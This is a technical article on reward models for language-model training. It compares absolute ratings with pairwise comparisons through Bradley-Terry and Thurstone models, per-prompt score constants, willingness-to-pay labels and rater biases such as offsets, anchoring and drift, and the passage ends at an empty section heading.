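# Combining absolute ratings and pairwise comparisons in one reward model

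## What a rating and a comparison each tell a reward model

A reward model gives an output a numerical score, and its developers train it to give higher scores to outputs that people would think better. When the output comes from a language model, the reward model takes in the prompt and the answer together and returns one number. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model by adding a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a score, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on the subject.

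Developers then use the score to change a second model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $r_\theta(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the language model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a copy from before. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. There are simpler uses too. In rejection sampling, developers generate many answers, keep those with the highest scores and train on them. In best-of-N sampling they leave the language model alone and just pick the top-scoring answer out of N. Some tasks need none of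 this, because a program can check the result against a known solution or a set of software tests. As Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a learned reward model also covers the questions for which nobody has an answer key.

Companies pay annotators for labels, often through a vendor. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), for example, three to five people judged most pairs of answers. Chatbot users also supply labels when they click on the better of two replies. Other AI models can stand in for annotators, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. All these labels are less reliable than laboratory measurements. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists instructions, cultural context and time pressure among the influences on them, and warns that an annotator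 may reward a confident tone even when the answer is wrong.

### One prompt, two answers

A prompt from Lambert's lecture, "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence", might get two answers. Answer A is that air scatters the blue part of sunlight more strongly than the red part. Answer B is that sunlight contains every colour and the air spreads the blue around. Both are correct but a little short on detail.

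A rating is an absolute judgement of one item on a scale. It is called a Likert rating when the scale has a few ordered categories, such as 1 to 5. For example, an annotator might rate item A 3 out of 5 and then give item B a 3 as well.

Next the annotator sees the two answers side by side and chooses A, because it mentions what happens to the other colours. A judgement of which of two items is better is called a comparison. If the annotator also records how much better A is, such as "slightly better" or "much better", the label is a graded preference. If the annotator finds neither answer better and the form allows it, the label is a tie.

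The word "Likert" causes some confusion because practitioners use it for graded preferences as well as ratings. Lambert gives an example of a five-point preference form that runs from "A much better" at 1 to "B much better" at 5. A 3 on that form is a tie between two answers, while a 3 on a rating form means that a single answer is middling. Lambert's other example has eight points, an even number, so it has no tie. Wang and colleagues also left out the tie, to keep annotators from staying neutral. Their form had three strengths of preference in each direction, plus an option for pairs in which both answers were too bad to be worth ranking.

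Learning from any of these labels requires an assumption about how they are generated. Models usually assume that each answer has a latent quality, an unobserved number on which both its ratings and its comparison results depend. This quality is written $q_A$ for answer A and $q_B$ for answer B. The models below differ in how they relate quality to labels.

### From comparisons to scores

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and which Zermelo had already proposed in 1929. Give each answer a positive strength, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and let A win in proportion to its share of the total:

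$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}.$$

A neural network naturally produces numbers of either sign, so write each strength as $p = e^{q}$. Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{q_A}$ then gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(q_A - q_B)}} = \sigma(q_A - q_B),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Suppose A leads by 1. Its strength is then $e$, about 2.72, for every 1 that B has, so A wins 2.72 comparisons out of 3.72, or 73%. A lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 0 is a coin toss.

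For training, the reward model's score takes the place of latent quality. Let $y_w$ be the winner of a comparison and $y_l$ the loser. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big).$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Each comparison pushes the two scores apart with a force of $1 - \sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the winner's current lead. The force is 0.5 when the scores are level and falls to about 0.05 when the winner leads by 3. It rises above 0.5, up to 1, when the model has the order wrong, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) is not quite right that the push is largest for pairs with similar scores.

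In the older statistical literature, each item has its own free parameter, and judges compare the same items many times. A reward model instead computes each answer's score from its text, using parameters that all answers share. It can therefore learn from prompts where each pair has only one label, and it can score answers that nobody has judged.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone had reached a similar formula by another route, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). Thurstone worked with things like handwriting specimens, and started from the observation that the same person, shown the same pair twice, may judge it differently. So let the perceived quality of an answer vary from one look to the next, following a normal distribution around $q$ with standard deviation $s$. A wins whenever its draw comes out higher than B's. If the two draws are independent, their difference is also normal,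 with mean $q_A - q_B$ and variance $2s^2$, and therefore

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{q_A - q_B}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution function. This is Thurstone's Case V, the simplest of five versions, in which every item has the same amount of noise. Thurstone recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling". Its training loss has the same form as before:

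$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TV}} = -\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)}{\sqrt{2}\,s}\right).$$

The data cannot determine $s$, so the analyst picks a convenient unit. For image quality, *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk, 2017) sets $\sqrt{2}\,s$ to 1.4826, so that an image with a lead of 1 has a 75% chance of winning. If 23 of 30 observers prefer one image to another, the estimated gap between them is 1.08 units.

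*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) analyzes a survey in which researchers in Vienna asked 303 students to compare six universities for a semester abroad. London beat Paris by 186 to 91, and 26 students had no preference. Cattelan split the undecided students evenly, which gives London 199 of 303, or 65.7%. With Stockholm fixed at zero, the fitted Thurstone model put London at 0.982 and Paris at 0.561, and the gap of 0.421 implies a 66% chance that a student prefers London to Paris. The model had to fit fifteen pairs of universities with five free parameters, so a close match on this pair was not guaranteed.

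Cattelan writes both models as $P(A \succ B) = F(q_A - q_B)$, where $F$ is a logistic curve for Bradley–Terry and a normal curve for Thurstone. *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) calls these the logistic and probit cases. In *A logistic approximation to the cumulative normal distribution*, Bowling, Khasawneh and colleagues (2009) found that rescaling by a factor of 1.702 brings the two curves closest, with a gap of at most 0.0095. The table uses that factor to put both models on the logistic scale.

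| Lead of A over B | A wins, Bradley–Terry | A wins, Thurstone Case V | Bradley–Terry loss if A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 72.2% | 0.313 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 88.0% | 0.127 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 0.049 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.007 |

The curves differ most at a lead of almost exactly 1, where the difference is about one percentage point. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) reports that the fitted scores are also nearly identical in practice. The logistic function is more convenient because it has a closed form. But at a lead of 5, Bradley–Terry gives the weaker answer a 0.67% chance of winning, about four times the 0.17% that Case V gives it. A careless label on a lopsided pair is therefore penalized more heavily under the normal curve, and the gap widens as the lead grows.

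### From ratings to scores

A rating needs no opponent. A regression reward model is trained to predict the rating itself, usually by minimising the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MSE}} = \big(r_\theta(x,y) - s_y\big)^2,$$

where $s_y$ is the rating that answer $y$ received. If the model scores answer A at 3.4 and the annotator gave it a 3, the loss is 0.16. If three annotators give the same answer 2, 3 and 4, the score with the lowest total loss is their mean, 3. Wang and colleagues trained one such model on a helpfulness scale with five steps, coded 0 to 4, and Bradley–Terry models on comparisons of answers from the same collection.

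The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves it unchanged. Squared error also depends on where the scores sit on the rating scale. If a regression model's predictions were perfect, adding 10 to each would raise the loss on every answer from 0 to 100. Squared error also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which assumes that people use the numbers as if they were evenly spaced.

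Whether that assumption is safe depends on the kind of scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order has meaning. Finishing places in a race are ordinal, because the runner in second place could be a second or a minute behind the winner. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, the gaps also have meaning, but the zero is arbitrary. "Cardinal" is a looser term. Economists use it for scales whose gaps have meaning, while researchers who work on ratings usually use it for a number that a person gives directly to one item as an absolute amount.

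The fitted qualities of a Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model form an interval scale if the model's assumptions about noise are correct, whereas win counts give only an order. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk cite a study by Zerman and colleagues in which fitted scores tracked people's direct ratings more closely than win counts did. The labels on a Likert scale guarantee only that a 4 is above a 3, although the ratings look cardinal because they are numbers with a level.

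### What subtraction throws away

Developers can collect only ratings and derive comparisons by subtracting one rating from the other, but this can lose preferences that annotators express when they see two answers side by side. In the running example, the annotator preferred A when shown both answers together, but the subtraction gives 3 − 3 = 0, so the pair becomes a tie or drops out of the training data. Lambert describes a common variant, in which developers pair the highest-rated answer to a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

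As a made-up example, suppose a rater gives a 3 to any answer whose latent quality lies between −1 and 1 on the logistic scale. Answers A, at 0.5, and B, at −0.3, both get a 3, yet A leads by 0.8 and would win 69% of comparisons. Answer C, at 1.1, gets a 4 and answer D, at 0.9, gets a 3 because the cut-off at 1 falls between them, though C would win only 55% of comparisons. Subtracting the ratings therefore gives a difference of 0 for A and B, which people can tell apart fairly well, and 1 for C and D, which they can hardly tell apart.

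Wang and colleagues could check for the first of these errors because their annotators had both rated and compared the same answers. Among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, 45.5% still showed a consistent preference for one answer. Part of that figure may be due to chance, because the annotators had to pick a side. If three people tossed coins to choose between the two "slightly better" options, they would all agree one time in four. They would appear to agree more often where there were four or five labels, since Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar. Wang and colleagues also report that comparisons made from ratings were lacklustre training data for Bradley–Terry models in early experiments, but they give no numbers.

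Subtracting the two ratings also loses their absolute level. A pair rated 5 and 4 and a pair rated 2 and 1 both become "better by one point", and the difference doesn't show that the first two answers were good and the last two poor.

So neither label can simply replace the other. Comparisons separate A from B but lack a level: as Cattelan points out, two people can give identical preferences when one likes every item and the other dislikes them all. Ratings have a level but lack a common scale, since one person's 3 may be another's 4, and Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that even a single person's scale can shift from one day to the next. A joint model tries to make each supply what the other lacks. It gives every answer one latent quality and looks for the values that best explain all the labels at once, by maximising the joint likelihood

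$$\prod_{\text{ratings}} P(s_i \mid q_i) \;\times \prod_{\text{comparisons}} P(i \succ j \mid q_i, q_j).$$

The Bradley–Terry or Thurstone model gives the probability of a comparison with little or no change. The probability of a rating is harder to model because it depends on how a particular person turns quality into a number.

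## What comparisons alone cannot recover

Adding the same number to every score leaves the Bradley–Terry loss unchanged. So does adding a different number for each prompt, as long as annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The proof takes two lines. Let $c(x)$ be any number that depends only on the prompt, and let $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$ be a second reward model. Then

$$\begin{aligned} P'(A \succ B) &= \sigma\big([r(x,A) + c(x)] - [r(x,B) + c(x)]\big) \\ &= \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = P(A \succ B). \end{aligned}$$

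The two models fit every comparison within a prompt equally well, so more of these comparisons cannot show which is right. Suppose the two answers about the blue sky, A and B, score 0.5 and −0.3, while two poor answers to a question about paracetamol doses, E and F, score −1 and −2. A beats B 69% of the time, and E beats F 73% of the time. Adding 3 to the scores of E and F does not change either percentage, but the two poor answers now outscore the two good ones.

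### Separate pieces of a graph

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) cites the classical result for the Bradley–Terry model that if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, the comparisons determine all the qualities up to one constant. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that fixing this constant requires an extra constraint, and Cattelan, for example, set the quality of one item, Stockholm, to zero.

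When annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the graph has no links between prompts. It therefore has at least one separate piece per prompt, each with its own free constant. The 7,118 pairs that Wang and colleagues kept make roughly 7,100 pieces of two answers each. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) describes this as the usual situation, with N/2 comparisons for N answers. If each answer had its own free parameter, a single label per pair would not even determine the gap between the two scores, because the loss keeps falling as the winner's lead grows.

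A shared neural network helps estimate the gaps, because single labels on many similar pairs can substitute for repeated labels on one pair. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated gaps converge to the true ones if the true reward is smooth enough and comparisons are plentiful. But a network that reads the prompt can add almost any function of the prompt, $c(x)$, to its scores without changing the loss. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's.

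In practice the network does learn something about how answers to different prompts compare. If complete answers win on thousands of prompts, it will probably learn to score complete answers highly everywhere. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) pooled 1,512 answers to 378 prompts, scored them with six existing reward models and kept the top 30% by each model's scores. The kept answers had mean human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on a scale from 0 to 4, against 2.83 for a random selection. They then subtracted from each score the average score of twelve other answers to the same prompt, which removes $c(x)$ without changing any ranking within a prompt. The mean rating of the kept answers fell for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For the three models trained on comparisons, it fell by 0.15, 0.26 and 0.33. If the levels these three assigned to prompts had been arbitrary, removing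 them should not have lowered the ratings.

Still, nothing in the loss guarantees a sensible level, and two training runs may settle on different ones. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, ran into this when they combined several reward models into an ensemble. If each model has its own $c(x)$, the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. They therefore added a small penalty to the loss,

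$$\eta\,\big(r(x,y_w) + r(x,y_l)\big)^2,$$

which for any given gap is lowest when the two scores are equal and opposite. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the same penalty. It makes the models agree, but only by convention: two excellent answers and two dreadful ones with the same gap between them are both pulled towards an average of zero.

Learning the level of each prompt's answers from data requires something that links answers across prompts. Sun and colleagues propose asking annotators to compare answers to different prompts. They argue that this would also make the labels more accurate, since such answers tend to differ more in quality. In their model, for one choice of annotator skill and spread in answer quality, annotators get 67.5% of same-prompt pairs right. If average quality varied as much between prompts as answer quality does within a prompt, they would get 72.5% of cross-prompt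 pairs right. The calculation assumes that people find it no harder to compare a limerick with a tax calculation than to compare two limericks, which seems doubtful. Ratings can also provide the link, since they place answers to every prompt on one scale.

### Where the constant cancels

For much of RLHF the missing constant does no harm. Picking the best of N answers to one prompt depends only on their order. In KL-regularised training, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) sets out, the best possible language model is

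$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}.$$

Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, and the factor cancels.

A large $c(x)$ can make that optimum harder to reach, though. A simple policy-gradient algorithm raises the probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its score. If $c(x)$ is large, the algorithm raises the probability of good and bad answers alike and needs many samples for these increases to average out. *Direct Preference Optimization* identifies this as a source of unstable training. A common remedy is to sample several answers to the same prompt and subtract their mean score from each score. The result, called the answer's advantage, does not depend on $c(x)$. If four answers score 11, 10, 10 and 9, their advantages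 are 1, 0, 0 and −1, the same as for scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1.

### Filtering data and rejecting every answer

The level matters when a developer applies one cut-off across many prompts. If the developer keeps the two highest-scoring answers among A, B, E and F for training, those are the two good answers about the sky under the original scores, but the two poor answers about paracetamol under the shifted scores.

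Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also measured what a reward model gains from learning the level. For a group of answers to one prompt, with scores $r_i$, ratings $h_i$ and errors $e_i = r_i - h_i$, the squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (e_i - \bar e)^2 + (\bar r - \bar h)^2.$$

If two answers have ratings of 3 and 1 and the model predicts 4 and 2, the gap is correct and the whole error of 1 is in the last term of the loss. The experiment compared otherwise matched models trained on four answers to each of 5,239 prompts, using either the full loss, the loss without its last term, or a version whose last term used the mean rating of a different prompt. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models (1.7 billion parameters) with the full loss selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those without the last term, and 0.111 higher than those with the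 wrong means. The full loss did best with every random seed. However, the models without the last term ranked answers within a prompt slightly more accurately (76.1% against 75.3%), so choosing a model by that measure alone would have led to the worse filter. The gain is modest for a five-step scale, but it came from information that comparisons within prompts leave out.

Someone also needs a level to decide that no answer is good enough. Best-of-N sampling always returns a winner, even if all N answers are bad. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, give annotators the option to reject both answers, and fix the score of rejection at zero. The choice probabilities become

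$$P(A) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{1 + e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}, \qquad P(\text{reject both}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}.$$

In an ordinary comparison, annotators would split evenly between two answers that both score −2, and also between two that both score +2. Here annotators can also reject both answers, which they do 79% of the time for the first pair and 6% of the time for the second. Wang and colleagues' form had a similar option, but they excluded those labels from their data.

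The zero is specific to each prompt, because people set a higher bar for a factual question than for a poem. A positive score means "acceptable for this prompt", so answers to different prompts can have equal scores without being equally good. A zero also doesn't make refusal reliable. Rho and Lee trained a small reward model on simulated labels from a sentiment classifier and tested it on 1,000 movie-review prompts. With one sample per prompt, the model wrongly accepted 104 outputs. With the best of 32 samples, it wrongly accepted 210, because the highest of many noisy scores is often an overestimate. Sampling in two batches of 16, with a stricter threshold, cut the number to 63 and lowered the mean true score only from 0.486 to 0.466.

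### Trading one prompt against another

Training also involves tradeoffs between prompts, because a change that improves some answers may make others worse. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that comparisons cannot show which tradeoffs are worthwhile. In their example, one candidate model fixes a dangerous medical error, worth 100 units, and another improves the style of two answers, worth 0.2 units each. The second model wins on two of the three prompts, but the first is far more valuable.

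The per-prompt constant does not affect which candidate model comes out ahead, because it adds the same total to every model's score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions imply the same preferences between models exactly when $r_1(x,y) = a\,r_2(x,y) + b(x)$, where $b(x)$ can vary freely across prompts but $a$ must be positive and the same for all of them.

The setup assumes a developer with consistent preferences over whole language models. These preferences imply a preference between any two answers to a prompt, found by comparing models that differ only on that prompt. An algorithm must choose from a set of feasible models using only data on which answer is better. The theorem is that no such algorithm chooses the developer's favourite for every possible combination of preferences and feasible models.

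The proof uses only two feasible models, which differ on two prompts. Model 1 is better on the first prompt and model 2 is better on the second. Two developers could agree about which answer is better on every prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so that one prefers model 1 and the other prefers model 2. Their comparison data would be identical, so the algorithm must return the same model to both, and that model is wrong for one of them.

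This result is valid, but it describes the worst case and does not apply where one feasible model is best on every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence that real training involves trade-offs between prompts. In one run, the loss on 27 of 100 validation examples was higher at the end than at the start. Some of those increases could be ordinary failures to generalise, which better weights would not fix.

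Their remedy is to ask annotators for their willingness to pay: the most they would spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. If the amount is $w$, the reward model minimises

$$\big(r(x,y_{\text{better}}) - r(x,y_{\text{worse}}) - w\big)^2.$$

Five labellers gave more than 25,000 such judgements, each of which took about 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. The labellers did not actually pay the amounts they stated. Whitfill and Slocum then compared a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that fits these amounts with standard DPO, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

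In the experiment closest to the theorem, labellers judged two models that differed on only three prompts. They stated a preference and an amount for each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, the method that used amounts favoured the right model 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO. In the 48 trials where the two methods disagreed, the method that used amounts was right 91.7% of the time and DPO was right 33.3% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as right when the labeller was indifferent. Amounts helped, though plain comparisons were usually enough. The result may be somewhat inflated, both because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several designs and expanded one that looked promising, and because labellers may have chosen the overall winner by adding up the three amounts they had just named.

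The effect was larger in a simulation where a reward model supplied exact gaps as labels: the new method reached a mean reward 50% higher than DPO's. The amounts people say they would pay are much noisier than those labels. When Whitfill and Slocum trained on the real labels, the new method favoured the preferred answer in 51.6% of held-out pairs and DPO in 51.1%, both barely better than chance. Weighting each pair by its stated amount widened the gap to 56.7% against 52.8%. The unweighted figures also varied widely with $\beta$, from 65% for the new method and 50% for DPO at 0.01 to 34% for both at 0.25. These results are weak evidence that willingness to pay improves a full training run.

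### Do win rates already measure strength?

The theorem assumes that each label records the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model instead assumes that labels are noisy, and the noise carries information. If 88% of annotators prefer A to B, A's reward is about 2 higher than B's. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that the usual loss is lower when a model predicts these probabilities more accurately. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, but in their synthetic experiments, ordinary Bradley–Terry models still learned something about the size of gaps as well as their direction. Calling comparison data purely ordinal therefore goes too far.

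A win rate measures how reliably people notice a difference, which may not reflect how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of an obvious spelling mistake and dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would reject a response with either flaw, so both gaps look huge. Win rates also saturate. A reward lead of 5 means a 99.3% win rate and a lead of 10 means 99.995%, and telling these apart would take several hundred labels on a single pair.

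Inferring utility gaps from win rates also requires equal noise on every pair. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that if annotators' precision can differ from pair to pair, any set of utilities with the right order can fit the same win rates. An 88% win rate could come from a gap of 1 judged with precision 2, or a gap of 4 judged with precision 0.5. There is reason to doubt that the noise is equal in practice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that inconsistency in two RLHF datasets was systematic and leaned in one direction. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

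However, one of Whitfill and Slocum's arguments against Bradley–Terry does not work. They observe that the stated amounts do not follow a logistic distribution, but the model assumes logistic noise only when people judge the same pair. It does not restrict how gaps are distributed across different pairs.

### Dollars and Likert points

Money has a natural unit, but it is a common unit of value only if a dollar means the same to everyone, and a wealthy labeller may offer $30 where a student offers $3. Whitfill and Slocum avoid part of the problem by aiming at one developer's preferences instead of adding up a population's. Their labels still came from five people, so they divided each person's amounts by that person's standard deviation. They justify this by the theorem that rescaling a reward is harmless, but the theorem holds only if the same factor is used for all prompts. Each pair in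 their training data had a single labeller, so separate factors can give different prompts different units. If one labeller got the medical questions and named large amounts for good reason, the division would erase the information those amounts were meant to supply.

Ratings are limited too, because the steps between levels can be uneven and the scale is short. On a scale from 1 to 5, the largest possible improvement is 4 points and the smallest is 1, so no single fix can count for more than four small ones, whereas the ratio in the medical example was 500 to 1. Whitfill and Slocum object instead that 1 out of 5 is not "meaningfully 5 times less good than 5/5". That is true, but it is a weaker objection because their theorem requires only comparable gaps between levels, not meaningful ratios.

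Willingness to pay, by contrast, measures only the difference between two responses. We can't tell from an offer of $5 to replace F with E whether E is safe to show to anyone.

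## How raters use a scale: offsets, anchoring and drift

A rating of answer E would supply the level that a comparison lacks, but the number would depend partly on who gave it. The simplest model of this adds a rater offset, the constant amount by which one person scores above or below others for the same quality:

$$y_{ir} = q_i + b_r + \varepsilon_{ir}.$$

Here $y_{ir}$ is the rating that rater $r$ gives item $i$, $q_i$ is the item's latent quality (now measured in rating points), and $b_r$ is the rater's offset. The noise $\varepsilon_{ir}$ is the part of the rating that would change if the same rater rated the item again.

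A more realistic version lets raters use more or less of the scale and lets their standards move:

$$y_{irt} = a_r\, q_i + b_{rt} + \varepsilon_{irt}.$$

The stretch $a_r$ is below 1 for a rater who bunches scores together and above 1 for one who spreads them out. The offset now depends on the time $t$, and its change is called scale drift. The form also has a highest category, which causes saturation: once an answer reaches that category, a better answer can't score any higher.

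Suppose two summaries of an article, G and H, have true qualities of 4 and 3. Without noise or rounding, the four faults look like this:

| Fault | Example | Rating of H | Rating of G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $a = 1$, $b = 0$ | 3 | 4 |
| Offset | $b = -1$ | 2 | 3 |
| Stretch | $a = 0.5$, $b = 1.5$ | 3 | 3.5 |
| Drift | $b$ falls from 0 to −1 after H | 3 | 3 |
| Saturation | $b = 2$, scale ends at 5 | 5 | 5 |

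An offset doesn't change the gap between the ratings of G and H if the same person rates both. The other three faults shrink or eliminate that gap.

### Strict and lenient raters

Offsets can be large enough to hide a real trend. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied 2,611 recordings of an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers had scored the recordings on nine criteria between March and August 2026. Two reviewers who worked on the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations on the overall index. The batch, which reflects any change in the agent from one fortnight to the next, explained 1.4% of the variance in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this share to 16.2%.

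The stricter reviewer joined in May, just as the agent was getting better, so the raw scores rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month, while the scores adjusted for reviewer rose by 0.102. The scores given by the one reviewer who worked throughout rose by 0.124, so the improvement doesn't depend on the adjustment.

Even one offset per reviewer was too simple here. The stricter reviewer scored latency (the agent's delay in replying) 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer did, but scored conversation structure only 0.13 lower and flagged fewer critical failures. The two agreed about whether the video had frozen but disagreed about how long a pause was acceptable.

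That is one pair of people, and typical offsets may be smaller. *Influence of pairing in examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* covers 325 examiners for a European diploma in anaesthesiology. Their leniency had a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 1.13 for the candidates' ability. The study concludes that candidates account for around three times more variance than examiners, but that is roughly the ratio of the standard deviations, and the ratio of the variances is about seven. Language models that act as judges have offsets too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) ranked several of them from severe to lenient on 977 student essays, and the order was the same whether they were compared with the human scores or with the judges' own average.

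### Anchoring on earlier items

Anchoring is the pull of earlier items or numbers on the current rating. Wang and Pananjady (2022), in *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation*, measured it with a task that has a right answer. Online workers saw ten circles one at a time and, without going back, placed each in one of ten bands, from the smallest 10% of the set to the largest 10%. Twenty-five workers saw five small circles and then five large ones. Another 25 saw the same five large circles twice, in random order each time. The first group gave the last five circles an average of 8.99 out of 10, and the second group gave them 6.78.

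Most of that gap comes from the instructions rather than from error. They asked for each circle's place within the set of ten, so a perfect judge would have averaged 8 in the first group and 5.5 in the second. The second group alone provides cleaner evidence, because its average for the same five circles fell from 7.94 on the first showing to 6.78 on the second.

In another experiment, Wang and Pananjady tested whether this can reverse an order. Fifty workers saw the smallest of five circles, then three large ones, then the second smallest. The last circle was bigger than the first, but 40 of the 50 workers did not score it higher. Asked afterwards which was bigger, 25 remembered correctly, but 16 of those 25 had still scored the two circles the wrong way. Guessing would also produce about 25 correct answers, so some of these workers may have been lucky. Either way, the errors came from seeing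 the circles separately, since the sizes were chosen so that anyone could tell them apart on the same page.

It is less clear how far this applies to expert judgement. Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, review three experiments in which medical examiners gave a student lower marks after seeing a strong performance and higher marks after seeing a weak one, with a typical effect of 0.6 standard deviations. They found no such effect in their own data, which came from a real exam with detailed marking prompts.

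One annotator for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reported giving lower subjectivity scores after a run of highly subjective texts. An anchor can also make ratings look better than they are, because raters who all lean towards the same number agree more without being more accurate. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), showing raters an anchor made their ratings significantly more consistent in one of two set-ups.

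### Drift over hours and months

Yeates and colleagues did find drift within an exam session. Between live candidates, examiners at Keele University's medical school scored videos of students, and some examiners saw a given video early in the session while others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the videos averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late, a difference of about 0.35 standard deviations. Since the videos were the same, the examiners' scoring must have changed. The live scores showed no such trend, perhaps because students' performances also vary over a session.

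The direction of drift is hard to predict. Yeates and colleagues cite one exam in which scores rose by 0.88% per station over ten stations, and another in which they fell by 3.27% between the first and last groups. Neither study could rule out a change in the students.

Drift can also be sudden. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether contrastive phrases in research papers were annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch on a different day, with no trend within either batch.

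The largest study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), used votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors write a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The last option adds an absolute judgement to a comparison. The analysis includes only the 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from May 2023 to August 2024. The mean share was 17.1%.

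The share rose by 1.90 points a month within the same voters, whom the site identifies by network address, so a change in who votes would not explain the rise. Newcomers who arrived later were also harsher on their first vote. Seeing a strong model in one vote did not make voters harsher in the next, so they were not reacting to the last thing they saw. Chen and colleagues think that people's standards rose as AI in general improved, but they can't separate this from voters reading more closely. Harder prompts may also explain part of the rise, since the data contain no prompt text to check. Controlling for language, length and difficulty lowered the trend only to 1.57 points a month.

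In 2024, the comparisons held steady while "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner changed by 0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13. That share fell during 2023, when there were few votes, so the contrast is clear only for the later period.

This kind of drift can hide improvement in the models. An average model from August 2024 would be expected to take about 78% of the points against one from May 2023, yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in the first month and 20.6% in the last. A reward model trained on such labels from both years would learn two different standards for the same label.

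### When the scale runs out

On the median criterion, more than 90% of the interview recordings that Zhang and Esposito studied got full marks, so the scores could show improvement only on the few criteria with room for higher scores.

Scales with few steps also produce ties lower down the scale. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores in Peer Review* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis of NeurIPS 2016, where reviewers gave the same score to more than 30% of the pairs of papers they reviewed. Ties were more common among the top and middle papers, the ones a conference most needs to separate. Liu and colleagues used reviewers' rankings to split tied scores, which gave a ranking error about 30% lower than the best alternative on reviews from another conference. Adjusting the scores alone could not split these ties, because any adjustment would change a reviewer's equal scores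 in the same way.

### What a comparison cancels

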